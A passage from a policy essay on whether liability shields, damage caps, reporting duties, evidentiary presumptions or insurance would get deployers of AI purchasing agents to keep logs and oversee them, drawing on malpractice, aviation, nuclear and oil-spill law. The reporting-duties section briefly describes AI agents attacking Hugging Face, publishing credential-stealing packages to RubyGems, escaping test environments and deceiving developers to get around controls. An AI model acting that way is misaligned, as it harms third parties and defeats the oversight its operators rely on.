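Most services received few complaints and still had people review them, but services that received large numbers of automated complaints had stopped reviewing most of them, even though many were doubtful. In a sample drawn from 108 million complaints, mostly to Google's web search, nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the material didn't match the work it had supposedly copied.

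The pump maker's reviewers could face the same problem if its agent began placing thousands of orders a day. Zhao suggests that people approve defined batches of actions instead of confirming each one, partly because people who get constant requests may start approving them automatically. A purchasing manager might approve up to 1,500 fittings from one supplier this month, and the purchasing system would then block an order for 10,000.

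### Conditions that depend on what a firm knows

The copyright law also shows how a shield can influence what companies look for. A website can lose its protection if it knows about specific infringing material and doesn't remove it promptly. Knowing in general that users infringe copyright isn't enough, and the law doesn't require websites to monitor what users upload. But courts can treat a website that deliberately avoids learning about infringement as if it knew.

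Urban and colleagues found that services put much of their effort into handling complaints. Nearly all checked whether complaints had the required parts, such as a signature and a statement of accuracy. An incomplete complaint could still count as knowledge, so staff spent time asking senders for missing details. At one service, employees searched up to six times for the material a complaint described.

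When services were unsure whether a complaint was valid, most removed the material, and four removed everything people asked them to. A copyright owner could seek up to $150,000 for each work, while a user whose material was wrongly removed was unlikely to sue. The law had therefore led services to respond to complaints quickly but not to assess them carefully.

Few services searched for infringement themselves, and those that didn't cited the cost of filtering software. A minority did filter uploads, often because of pressure from copyright owners or fear of lawsuits, so the knowledge rule wasn't the only influence on them. Many services also avoided publishing data on complaints, and one gave "the increased potential of being subject to a lawsuit" as a reason. The study relied on confidential accounts from 29 services, and Google provided part of the funding, but it is good evidence of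 how companies respond to these conditions.

Suppose the pump maker kept its shield unless it knew about a specific faulty order and failed to act. It would have good reason to answer suppliers' complaints quickly, but little reason to check its agent's log for unreported errors. Congress expected copyright owners to find infringement because they know which works they own. But the machine shop can't report a pattern of agent errors if it has seen only one order and doesn't know that software placed it.

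A shield for deployers should therefore require them to review a random sample of log entries every month, whether or not anyone complains. A company that skips the review should lose the protection. As with risk assessments under Utah's cybersecurity law, finding an error should not end the protection if the company fixes it and tells the people affected.

### Certifiers' incentives

The machine shop can verify a signature, but it can't inspect the pump maker's whole log or test its reviewers. It would have to rely on an auditor or certifier, which the pump maker would probably choose and pay.

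Suppose two certifiers each charge $20,000. One plants false orders, tests the stop button and fails three companies in ten. The other reads the company's written oversight policy and passes everyone. If both certificates give the same protection in court, a company has good reason to choose the second certifier. The strict certifier would then have to relax its tests or lose clients.

A certificate used only to reassure customers has some protection against this, because customers may learn to ignore a worthless one. A legal shield weakens that protection because a court must honor any valid certificate until the government withdraws the certifier's license.

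Even without a legal shield, customers may not notice that a certificate is worthless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy practices. TRUSTe claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One study found that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This is probably because untrustworthy websites gained the most from certification.

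California's new law on AI auditors bars payment that depends on the result, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. It could also repeat a random sample of their tests and publish how often each auditor fails its clients. The regulator could then look first at auditors with very low failure rates, although a low rate wouldn't prove that an auditor was lax.

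### Ranking the three promises

Identification is the easiest of the three promises to check, at least when an identifier is present, because any supplier's software can verify a signature in seconds. Logs are harder to check because an auditor needs access to them and an outside record to compare them with. Oversight is the hardest because an auditor has to test how people behave when they don't know which orders are part of the test.

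The ranking is probably reversed for safety value, with oversight first and identifiers last. An attentive reviewer can stop a bad order before it goes out. A log helps only after the first loss, but it can prevent the next one. An identifier helps only if the supplier notices it and decides to ask a question, so it would be more useful in trades where suppliers routinely phone about odd orders.

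If a shield gave the same protection for any one of the three promises, most deployers would choose identifiers, since they are the cheapest to provide. Lawmakers could offer a small reduction in liability for identifiers and a larger one for logs with an outside record. Oversight should earn a reduction only if reviewers catch most of the planted errors and the stop button works. If lawmakers can ask for only one promise, they should choose logging, because auditors also need the log to find orders without identifiers and approvals made in ten seconds.

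## Do shields and caps make firms less careful?

A company that owes less for the damage its agent does has less reason to prevent it, because someone else bears part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. The pump maker could keep a perfect log and satisfy every auditor, yet stop paying its purchasing manager to read orders closely.

### The case against shields

Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who criticized the Illinois bill, argues for liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company that builds or runs an AI system usually knows more about the system's dangers than any official, but it will spend too little on reducing them if other people bear the losses. If it has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to use what it knows. Weil prefers strict liability to negligence because courts in negligence cases tend to ask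 whether the company skipped a particular precaution, and rarely whether it should have released the system at all.

No company could pay for the worst disasters, so the threat of liability deters too little. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a failure caused limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe. This proposal is about developers of very powerful systems and would rarely affect a pump maker.

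The rest of it also applies to deployers and is a serious problem for shields. A shield's conditions can only list precautions that lawmakers can describe and auditors can check, while liability also covers precautions nobody listed. The pump maker's engineers may know that their agent makes mistakes when a supplier prices fittings by the box. No statute will mention that, but under full liability the pump maker still has a reason to fix it.

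Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, wanted Congress to impose strict liability for harm from some kinds of agent behavior, such as an agent pursuing its own goals or copying itself elsewhere. Arnold also proposed letting victims collect the full amount from any responsible company in the chain, and limiting contracts that push liability onto smaller firms. One option in the statement does include a shield. Lawmakers would first impose strict liability for the misuse of stolen or openly released models, then let developers apply for a safe harbor that reduces it.

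### Can other people make the company careful?

Defenders of shields reply that disclosure lets others demand care. A supplier that reads about an agent misreading order quantities can insist on confirming large orders by phone. A big customer can require a spending limit, and an insurer can charge more for an agent with a bad record. Haykel adds that, over time, once leading companies publish their safety practices, courts can compare other companies with them when deciding what reasonable care is. Disclosure by shielded firms could then make it easier to sue firms without a shield.

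Whether this is enough depends on how much pressure to be careful the shield removes and how much of it the readers of the disclosures can restore. The machine shop might read the pump maker's incident reports if it knew where to find them, but as a small supplier it can't dictate how a customer runs its purchasing.

### The pump maker's choice

Suppose closer review of the agent's orders costs the pump maker $12,000 a year and cuts its yearly chance of causing a $5 million loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. The review prevents $50,000 of harm a year on average, far more than it costs. The other figures are the same as when we calculated whether the company would accept a shield. Disclosure costs $10,000 a year, and a log raises the chance that the company has to pay for a loss from q0 to 0.6.

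When baseline liability is weak (q0 = 0.2), no shield gets the company to both disclose the log and pay for the review. Without a shield or the review, the company pays $20,000 a year on average. The review would save it $10,000 but cost $12,000, so the company skips it. Disclosure and the review together would cost $22,000 before any damages, so even full immunity wouldn't make doing both worthwhile. The company will disclose without the review if the shield is larger than 83 percent, but by then the review would save it less than $5,000 a year.

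In this case, the company wasn't paying for the review even before the shield, because weak liability had already removed its incentive. The shield therefore didn't cause the lack of review.

Now let q0 be 0.5. Without a shield, the company would pay $50,000 a year if it skipped the review. With the review it pays $25,000 in damages and $12,000 for the review, or $37,000 in all, so it reviews. Under a shield that removes a share s of its liability, its costs with the review are:

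$30,000 × (1 − s) + $12,000 + $10,000

This falls below $37,000 once s is above 50 percent. (The earlier calculation gave 33 percent, but a company that reviews its orders has less liability to escape.) The company keeps reviewing as long as the review saves it more than it costs:

$30,000 × (1 − s) > $12,000

The firm keeps doing the review as long as the shield, s, is below 60 percent, so a shield between 50 and 60 percent gets it to disclose the log without dropping the review. With a larger shield, the firm still discloses the log but stops doing the review.

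| Chance of paying without a log | Shield | Does the company disclose? | Does it pay for the review? | Yearly chance of a loss | Average compensation to suppliers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | No | No | 2% | $20,000 |
| 0.2 | 55% | No | No | 2% | $20,000 |
| 0.2 | 90% | Yes | No | 2% | $6,000 |
| 0.5 | None | No | Yes | 1% | $25,000 |
| 0.5 | 55% | Yes | Yes | 1% | $13,500 |
| 0.5 | 70% | Yes | No | 2% | $18,000 |

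The range between 50 and 60 percent is narrow and would differ from company to company. A legislature would have to choose a value within it without knowing any of these numbers.

The example makes shields look better than they are because it assumes that a company either takes care or doesn't. In practice, the purchasing manager can spend ten minutes on an order, or six, or two. A company accepts a shield only if it expects to pay less for each accident than it would without one, so preventing an accident also saves it less. Any shield a company would accept therefore gives it some reason to take less care, unless something else offsets the smaller saving.

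If the company's engineers read the log and fix what they find, accidents could fall even though the shield weakens the incentive to prevent them. Pressure from customers and insurers would also help. At a 90 percent shield, the review saves the company $3,000 in damages, so the company would pay for it if skipping it also cost more than $9,000 a year in lost business or higher premiums. Suppliers who expect less compensation may also start checking orders themselves.

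The form of the shield also affects how careful a company is. On a $5 million loss, a 55 percent shield and a $2.25 million cap both leave the company owing $2.25 million and the victim bearing the rest. Suppose a spending limit would reduce the loss to $3 million. The company would then owe $1.35 million under the 55 percent shield, but it would still owe $2.25 million under the cap, so its liability would give it no reason to set the limit.

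### Hospitals after damage caps

Medicine has the most evidence on whether reducing liability makes people less careful. Many US states cap noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for pain and suffering rather than for medical bills or lost wages. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states adopted these caps.

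The study compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that made no such change. Each type of injury is rare, so the study pooled 22 measures of patient safety to get a clearer signal. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that a 2020 version of the study estimated a 16 percent rise in these injuries and a 31 percent fall in malpractice payouts per doctor.

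The result is surprising because doctors pay for so few of their mistakes even without a cap. A 2015 review on the law website Jotwell, based on an earlier draft, points out that only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and that a doctor's insurance premium usually doesn't depend on the doctor's own record. The review also notes that the injury counts come from hospital billing records, which miss many cases, and that some other change in the five states could have caused the increase. Deaths did not noticeably rise, and care got worse only gradually.

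Most other studies have found little or no effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review by Mello and colleagues, covered 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of a lawsuit and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link. Results were more mixed for other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction, where five of 12 studies found a significant link in some of their analyses. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a 2026 review by Courtemanche and Garuccio, concludes that caps on noneconomic damages generally haven't made patients worse off.

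Needleman objects that many of the studies were too small to detect an effect, and says that the estimates in all but one of those on legal reforms were consistent with worse care when liability fell. Needleman was arguing for a higher cap in California, and a hospital association funded Courtemanche and Garuccio, so neither source is neutral.

Some caps may also have had no effect on care because they didn't reduce what defendants paid. Sharkey (2005) studied jury verdicts and trial court judgments from 22 states and found that caps on noneconomic damages had no significant effect on total compensation. One explanation is that lawyers and juries put more of the award under lost earnings and medical costs, which the caps don't cover. Payouts fell in the five states Zabinski and Black studied, which suggests that those caps did reduce liability. That makes their study a better test than most,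 and I would give it more weight, though one study of five states can't settle the question.

The pump maker would probably respond more strongly than a doctor. It would pay for a bad order itself unless it had insurance, and nobody has trained it to put the machine shop's interests first.

Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no sign that care got worse after damage caps took effect. They found evidence, though, that care may improve when the law starts to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. If the same is true of AI agents, the standard of care a shield requires could matter more than exactly how much it reduces liability.

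### Military doctors whom patients can't sue

Damage caps only reduce liability, but researchers can study the effect of removing it in the US military health system. Active-duty service members can't sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, though their families can, and so can service members sent to civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to study how doctors treat patients who can't sue. They also followed patients whose local base hospital closed, which moved many service members to hospitals they could sue.

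*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) reports a study of records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Doctors' immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent and diagnostic testing by 22 percent. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, including in deaths and readmissions.

This is the best evidence that immunity doesn't have to make people careless. Doctors seem to have ordered the tests they dropped mostly to protect themselves. Deployers might likewise drop some approvals and warnings that exist only to look good in court. But service members are healthier than most patients, so poor care may do them less visible harm. Military doctors also still answer to superiors who can discipline them, while the pump maker has no such superior watching its agent.

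### Aircraft makers freed from lawsuits

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had helped drive the largest American makers of small planes out of the business or into bankruptcy. Customers could sue a manufacturer over any plane it had ever built, and many planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended product liability claims against the manufacturer once a small plane was 18 years old.

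*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that a plane was less likely to have an accident after its maker's liability ended. Tabarrok put the reduction at about 13.6 percent in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper describes the tests in detail and estimates a slightly smaller drop of 11 percent. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law. They found a drop of nearly the same size when they looked at only the planes that turned 18 after 1994. When they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, so age alone doesn't explain the drop.

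Owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer collect from the manufacturer, because they had more to lose from a crash. They retired old planes sooner, flew much less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. The manufacturers can't have caused the improvement in safety, since they had designed and built the planes at least 18 years earlier.

The study holds the manufacturer's care fixed, so it doesn't prove that shields make people safer. It doesn't test whether a manufacturer would design a worse plane if it expected no lawsuits, which is what critics of AI shields worry about. It does show that moral hazard affects victims as well as companies. Pilots could respond because they knew the risk and controlled the flight. The machine shop could take more care only if it knew it was dealing with an agent, and a pedestrian can do very little about somebody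 else's dispatch agent.

Liability can also do harm by keeping safer products off the market. Liability costs pushed up the price of new small planes and cut their sales, and the fleet grew older. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that this aging raised the fleet's accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Similarly, the machine shop would be no better off if fear of lawsuits kept the pump maker using an old, unreliable agent.

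### Nuclear power and oil spills

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the US nuclear industry owes after an accident. Each plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in installments. Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to decide what else to do.

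The pool also gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants, because it has to help pay for their accidents. An operator would lose its own reactor in a bad accident, and a federal regulator inspects every plant. So even with the cap, operators have strong reasons to be careful that have nothing to do with lawsuits. By contrast, the pump maker wouldn't lose its own factory if its agent ruined a supplier.

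Estimates of how much the cap is worth to the industry vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected that calculation and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates depend on the chance of an accident so bad that it has almost never happened. If the chance of $100 billion in losses above the cap is one in a million each year, the subsidy is worth $100,000 a year, but at one in 10,000 it is worth $10 million. Valuing a cap on liability for damage from AI agents would raise the same problem, with much less history to go on.

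Congress used a different design for oil spills. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore platform pays all the cleanup costs, however careful it was, but the act caps its liability for other damage. The cap was $75 million when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. A company loses the cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill as the law requires or refuses to help with the cleanup.

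The Oil Pollution Act's reporting condition is close to what a shield for agents would need, since a company that hides an accident loses its liability cap. But the act also relies on a large body of safety rules, and few such rules exist for AI agents that make purchases. BP said it wouldn't rely on the cap after Deepwater Horizon, and a federal judge later found that it had been grossly negligent, so we can learn little about how well the cap works from the best-known spill under the act.

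### The people who don't get paid

A shield can be unfair even if it leaves care unchanged. In the example with q0 at 0.5 and a 55 percent shield, the pump maker is as careful as before, but a supplier that loses $5 million collects $1.35 million on average instead of $2.5 million. The supplier gives up an average of $1.15 million in compensation, while the information disclosed in return mostly helps other people.

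Studies of accident rates don't measure what victims lose, and Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that a full account of malpractice reform would have to include it. The military example has the same gap. The rule against suing affects about 1.33 million active-duty service members, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026). Even if immunity does no harm on average, a member injured by a surgeon still can't sue, though since 2020 members have been able to claim compensation for malpractice from the Defense Department.

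A compensation fund could make up the difference. Haykel points to the federal vaccine injury program, which has paid out over $4 billion in industry money since the 1980s. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that company, which gives it some reason to be careful.

It is hard to settle who should pay to restore suppliers to their old position, which in this example would cost $11,500 a year ($25,000 minus $13,500). The pump maker would refuse the shield if it had to pay that much itself, because it would end up worse off. The money would have to come from those who benefit from its disclosures. If its reports helped 100 other companies that use the same agent avoid errors, $115 a year from each would be enough. That seems fair to me, but each company would have a strong incentive to let others pay.

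### Limits that might help

Many proposals withdraw the shield for gross negligence or recklessness. This exception would deter the worst conduct, but it wouldn't give a firm a reason to do the review in our example. American courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. By that test, skipping a $12,000 review that would prevent $50,000 of harm is ordinary negligence, so the shield would still apply.

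Excluding gross negligence from the shield also makes logs risky again. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a court will find the company grossly negligent because of a log. A 55 percent shield then removes only 44 percent of the company's liability on average, which is too little to make it join. Lawmakers would do better to require tested precautions for the shield, such as reviewers who catch most planted errors, and to define gross negligence narrowly.

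If a shield excluded deaths, serious injuries and very large losses, companies would remain fully liable where carelessness does the most damage. The Illinois bill did the opposite, protecting developers only when the harm was enormous. Companies would have less reason to be open about their worst accidents, but I think the exclusion is worthwhile for agents because, as with leniency, most of the lessons could still come from reports of near misses.

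Some state cybersecurity laws shield companies only from punitive damages, so victims keep their full compensation. This design is the fairest to the machine shop, but the pump maker would gain almost nothing from it, because courts rarely award punitive damages for an honest mistake. The shield would matter more to the developer of a very powerful system, but in that case it would remove the punitive damages that Weil relies on to deter catastrophes.

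Required insurance would at least make sure that deployers can pay the damages they still owe under a shield. A deployer might have $2 million in assets and a 20 percent chance of having to pay if there is no log. A supplier that loses $5 million because of that deployer's agent would then recover $400,000 on average. With a log, a 55 percent shield and enough insurance, the supplier could recover an average of $1.35 million. The victims of small companies might gain from a shield, but somebody would have to make those companies join, because the premiums would make the deal worse for them.

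Any dollar limit also needs adjusting for inflation. California set its malpractice cap at $250,000 in 1975 and didn't raise it until 2023. Needleman calculates that the cap would have had to reach about $1.26 million by late 2021 to keep its value.

An expiry date would let lawmakers correct a shield that turned out too generous, which is likely when nobody knows q0. But the date may not work unless the law also sets conditions for renewal. Congress meant the nuclear cap to last ten years, and has extended it so often that it now runs to the end of 2065. A shield for agents should lapse unless a regulator publishes figures on accidents, disclosures and unpaid losses, both for companies the shield covers and for those it doesn't. If it lapses, companies should stay protected for incidents they have already reported.

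## Could duties, legal presumptions or insurance obtain the same disclosure?

A legislature could get the pump maker to disclose its agent's log without offering a shield. It could require the company to keep and share the log, tell courts to presume that a missing log was unfavorable to the company, or leave insurers to demand it. The machine shop would keep its claim in each case. But these methods work only on firms that fear an inspector, a lawsuit or a higher premium, and many deployers have little reason to fear any of them.

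### Duties to report

OpenAI told European regulators about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but this may not show that the EU's reporting duty works. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that the duty may not have clearly covered the attack. Developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Act defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Property here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

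It is also unclear how far the act covers unreleased models. An internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was mainly responsible for the attack. A second model, which OpenAI released that July, also took part, and LawAI thinks this probably brought the whole incident within the act. OpenAI did not report an incident from May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

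California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026, normally within 15 days. According to LawAI, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if somebody is killed or injured. The third kind requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can't judge with confidence. An agent that escapes its test environment and hacks another company will often fall outside all four. The governor has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition.

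Even the reports California receives may contain little. LawAI notes that the developer only has to say when the incident happened, why it is reportable and whether the company was using the model internally, and add a "short and plain" account of events. Under SB 53, the emergency office can't demand a technical investigation or warn other developers with the same weakness, and the public sees only annual totals. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal model use. They can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly, and Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that some companies will respond to forced disclosure this way.

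New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report. Illinois modeled its SB 315 on the California and New York laws, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. SB 315 also requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Pressure from the White House may bring audits sooner. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

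None of the three state laws affects the pump maker, which uses an agent but doesn't train frontier models. The EU's rules for high-risk systems do apply to deployers, which must keep logs for at least six months and tell the system's provider and the authorities if they identify a serious incident. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that buys fittings probably won't count as high-risk even then.

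| Duty | Who must comply | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year | Signed July 2026 |
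| AI Act, most capable models (EU) | Developers | Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Deployers, along with developers | Keep logs for at least six months; report serious incidents | From December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| Crash-reporting order (US) | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Report crashes to the federal road safety agency | Since June 2021 |

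### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The 2021 crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the best American example of a disclosure duty for deployers, because it covers companies that operate robotaxis as well as those that build them. It applies to crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

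The order quickly made new information public without giving companies immunity in return. In June 2022, NHTSA published its first counts, which covered about ten months and showed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems and 130 involving fully automated ones.

The counts were hard to interpret, though. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes. Its cars send crash data back to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA warned that the figures weren't adjusted for the number of cars or the miles driven, so they couldn't show which system was safest. If deployers of purchasing agents had to report errors, those with full logs would similarly look worse than those with none. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum log from every deployer and publishing errors per thousand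 orders.

Reports can also omit important facts. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep a crash description confidential, in which case the public learns that a crash happened but not why.

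Regulators could discover the omission because the crash injured a woman and there was video of it, whereas the pump maker's wrong order led only to an invoice dispute. To uncover incidents like the wrong order, a disclosure duty on deployers would need inspections or a way for suppliers to report them themselves.

#### How large a fine would it take?

If the pump maker with weak baseline liability from the earlier example causes a $5 million loss, its chance of having to pay is 20 percent without a log and 60 percent with one. It keeps no log and skips the $12,000 review that would halve its 2 percent yearly risk of causing such a loss. On average, it pays $20,000 a year for losses.

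Suppose a law requires the company to keep the log and hand it over after a loss. Once the log exists, the $12,000 review is worth buying because it reduces damages by $30,000. The company would still pay $30,000 in damages, plus $12,000 for the review and $10,000 for disclosure. The total is $52,000, which is $32,000 more than it pays now. If inspectors visit one firm in ten each year, the fine for having no log must be more than $320,000 to make compliance cheaper.

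A duty makes safe firms pay for logging too. If an agent can order at most $5,000 of supplies at a time, a $10,000 log will almost never be worth the cost. Lawmakers could limit the duty to agents that can spend more than a set amount, move other people's money or put people in physical danger.

### Presumptions against missing records

A court can press a firm to disclose evidence, without relying on an inspector, by treating missing evidence as a reason to rule against the firm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for people injured by defective products, including software. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

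Suppose an AI agent that controls a home boiler overheats the water and scalds a tenant. The tenant can't see the agent's logs, but has enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The manufacturer can still try to prove that it wasn't, and the tenant must still prove the injury. Withholding the logs therefore helps the manufacturer only if they would damage its case more than the presumption does.

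The presumption wouldn't help the machine shop. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and they can't claim for a purely financial loss. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and importers. A deployer counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product, and the pump maker wouldn't do that by setting a spending limit.

Under a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, courts would have presumed that a deployer of a high-risk system had been careless if it defied a court order to disclose or preserve evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents with AI agents have since led to renewed calls for EU liability rules.

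The revised directive can't make a company disclose evidence it never had. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, but only if the claimant shows that a defect was likely. A duty to keep logs would help, because courts can also presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

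#### Destroyed records in US courts

American federal courts are more forgiving of lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it fails and the records can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavorable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

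If the pump maker automatically deletes its logs every 30 days and the shop complains on day 45, the pump maker has probably done nothing wrong. If it never switched on logging, it had no logs to preserve. Rule 37(e) therefore discourages companies from destroying logs during a dispute but gives them no reason to create any.

Lawmakers could go further and have courts presume that a deployer without an adequate log was careless and that its agent caused the loss. The pump maker could still escape liability by proving otherwise, for example with approval records from its purchasing system. Suppose the presumption raises the company's chance of having to pay damages when it has no log from 20 to 90 percent. If it did the review but kept no log, it would pay an average of $45,000 in damages plus $12,000 for the review, or $57,000. Keeping the log as well would lower the total to $52,000, so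 the company would keep it.

The table compares this with the 90 percent shield and with the duty, which carries a $400,000 fine and a one-in-ten chance of inspection. All three start from the same weak baseline liability.

| Rule | Keeps and shares a log? | Pays for the review? | Suppliers' losses a year | Compensation they receive | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
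| 90% shield | Yes | No | $100,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Duty with a fine | Yes | Yes | $50,000 | $30,000 | $52,000 |
| Presumption | Yes | Yes | $50,000 | $30,000 | $52,000 |

With these invented numbers, the duty and the presumption each get both the log and the review, while the shield gets only the log. The two measures cost the deployer $22,000 and save suppliers $50,000 in losses. The deployer prefers the shield to the other two options, which helps explain why companies support shields.

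But the presumption works here only if a company without a log expects to pay for more than 80 percent of the losses it causes. If three suppliers in ten never sue, because they can't afford to or don't know that an agent was involved, no presumption can reach that level. Agent identifiers would help, so lawmakers would do well to require them directly.

Innocent companies will sometimes lose too, for example when a server failure destroys the log of an order that an employee typed in. A court could accept other proof, and lawmakers could exempt a company that had been sending hashes of its log to a third party until the failure. Exempting every technical failure would encourage too many such failures.

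### Insurance

The fine and the presumption have little effect on a firm that can't pay. Under the same presumption, a deployer with only $2 million in assets would pay for the review but keep no log, because a $5 million judgment could cost it at most $2 million. If the law made the deployer insure against the full loss, the insurer would have money at stake and could require it to keep the log.

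The insurer could ask on the application form whether the deployer keeps logs, charge less for agents with a good record, and make cover conditional on the deployer handing over the log after a claim. When ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers similarly began to require multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, before they would sell a policy.

Insurers don't always check an applicant's answers until somebody makes a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics company's cyber policy because the company had wrongly said that it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems, and the two sides then agreed to cancel it. If an insurer of AI agents cancelled the pump maker's policy after finding that it had no log, the supplier could have a valid claim that nobody could pay. A compulsory policy should therefore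 pay the supplier first and let the insurer recover the money from the deployer.

#### Would an insurer want the log?

A log helps an insurer set its prices, but it also helps suppliers win their claims. Under the pump maker's weak baseline liability, the insurer expects to pay $20,000 a year without a log and $60,000 with one. Unless the log prevents more than two-thirds of the losses, the insurer is better off without it. Under the presumption, the insurer would expect to pay $90,000 without a log, so it would demand one even if the log prevented nothing. Insurance can therefore reinforce strong liability rules but can't replace them.

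An insurer also has no reason to publish what it learns. It might warn its own clients that agents misread boxes of ten as single fittings, but other insurers' clients wouldn't hear about it.

#### What the market has done so far

Some insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI, while startups have begun to sell policies made for it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies by adding standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry. Several large insurers had also asked state regulators to approve their own exclusions. Among the startups, Armilla offered cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combined insurance for agents with audits against its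 own standard.

This suggests insurers will cover some agents they have examined and would rather not cover the rest. A deployer whose ordinary policy excludes AI has a new reason to accept an audit, though it may just go uninsured. The exclusions would make little difference to the fittings order, because general liability policies mostly cover injuries and physical damage, not a supplier's lost money.

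Too little claims data is public yet to tell whether insured deployers keep better logs. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who pays when models cause damage, and insurers can't price a policy well until courts settle some of those disputes.

### Proposals to raise liability

In October 2026 the White House still preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but experts doubted that existing US law covered rogue agents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Several proposals in Congress would make such lawsuits easier to win:

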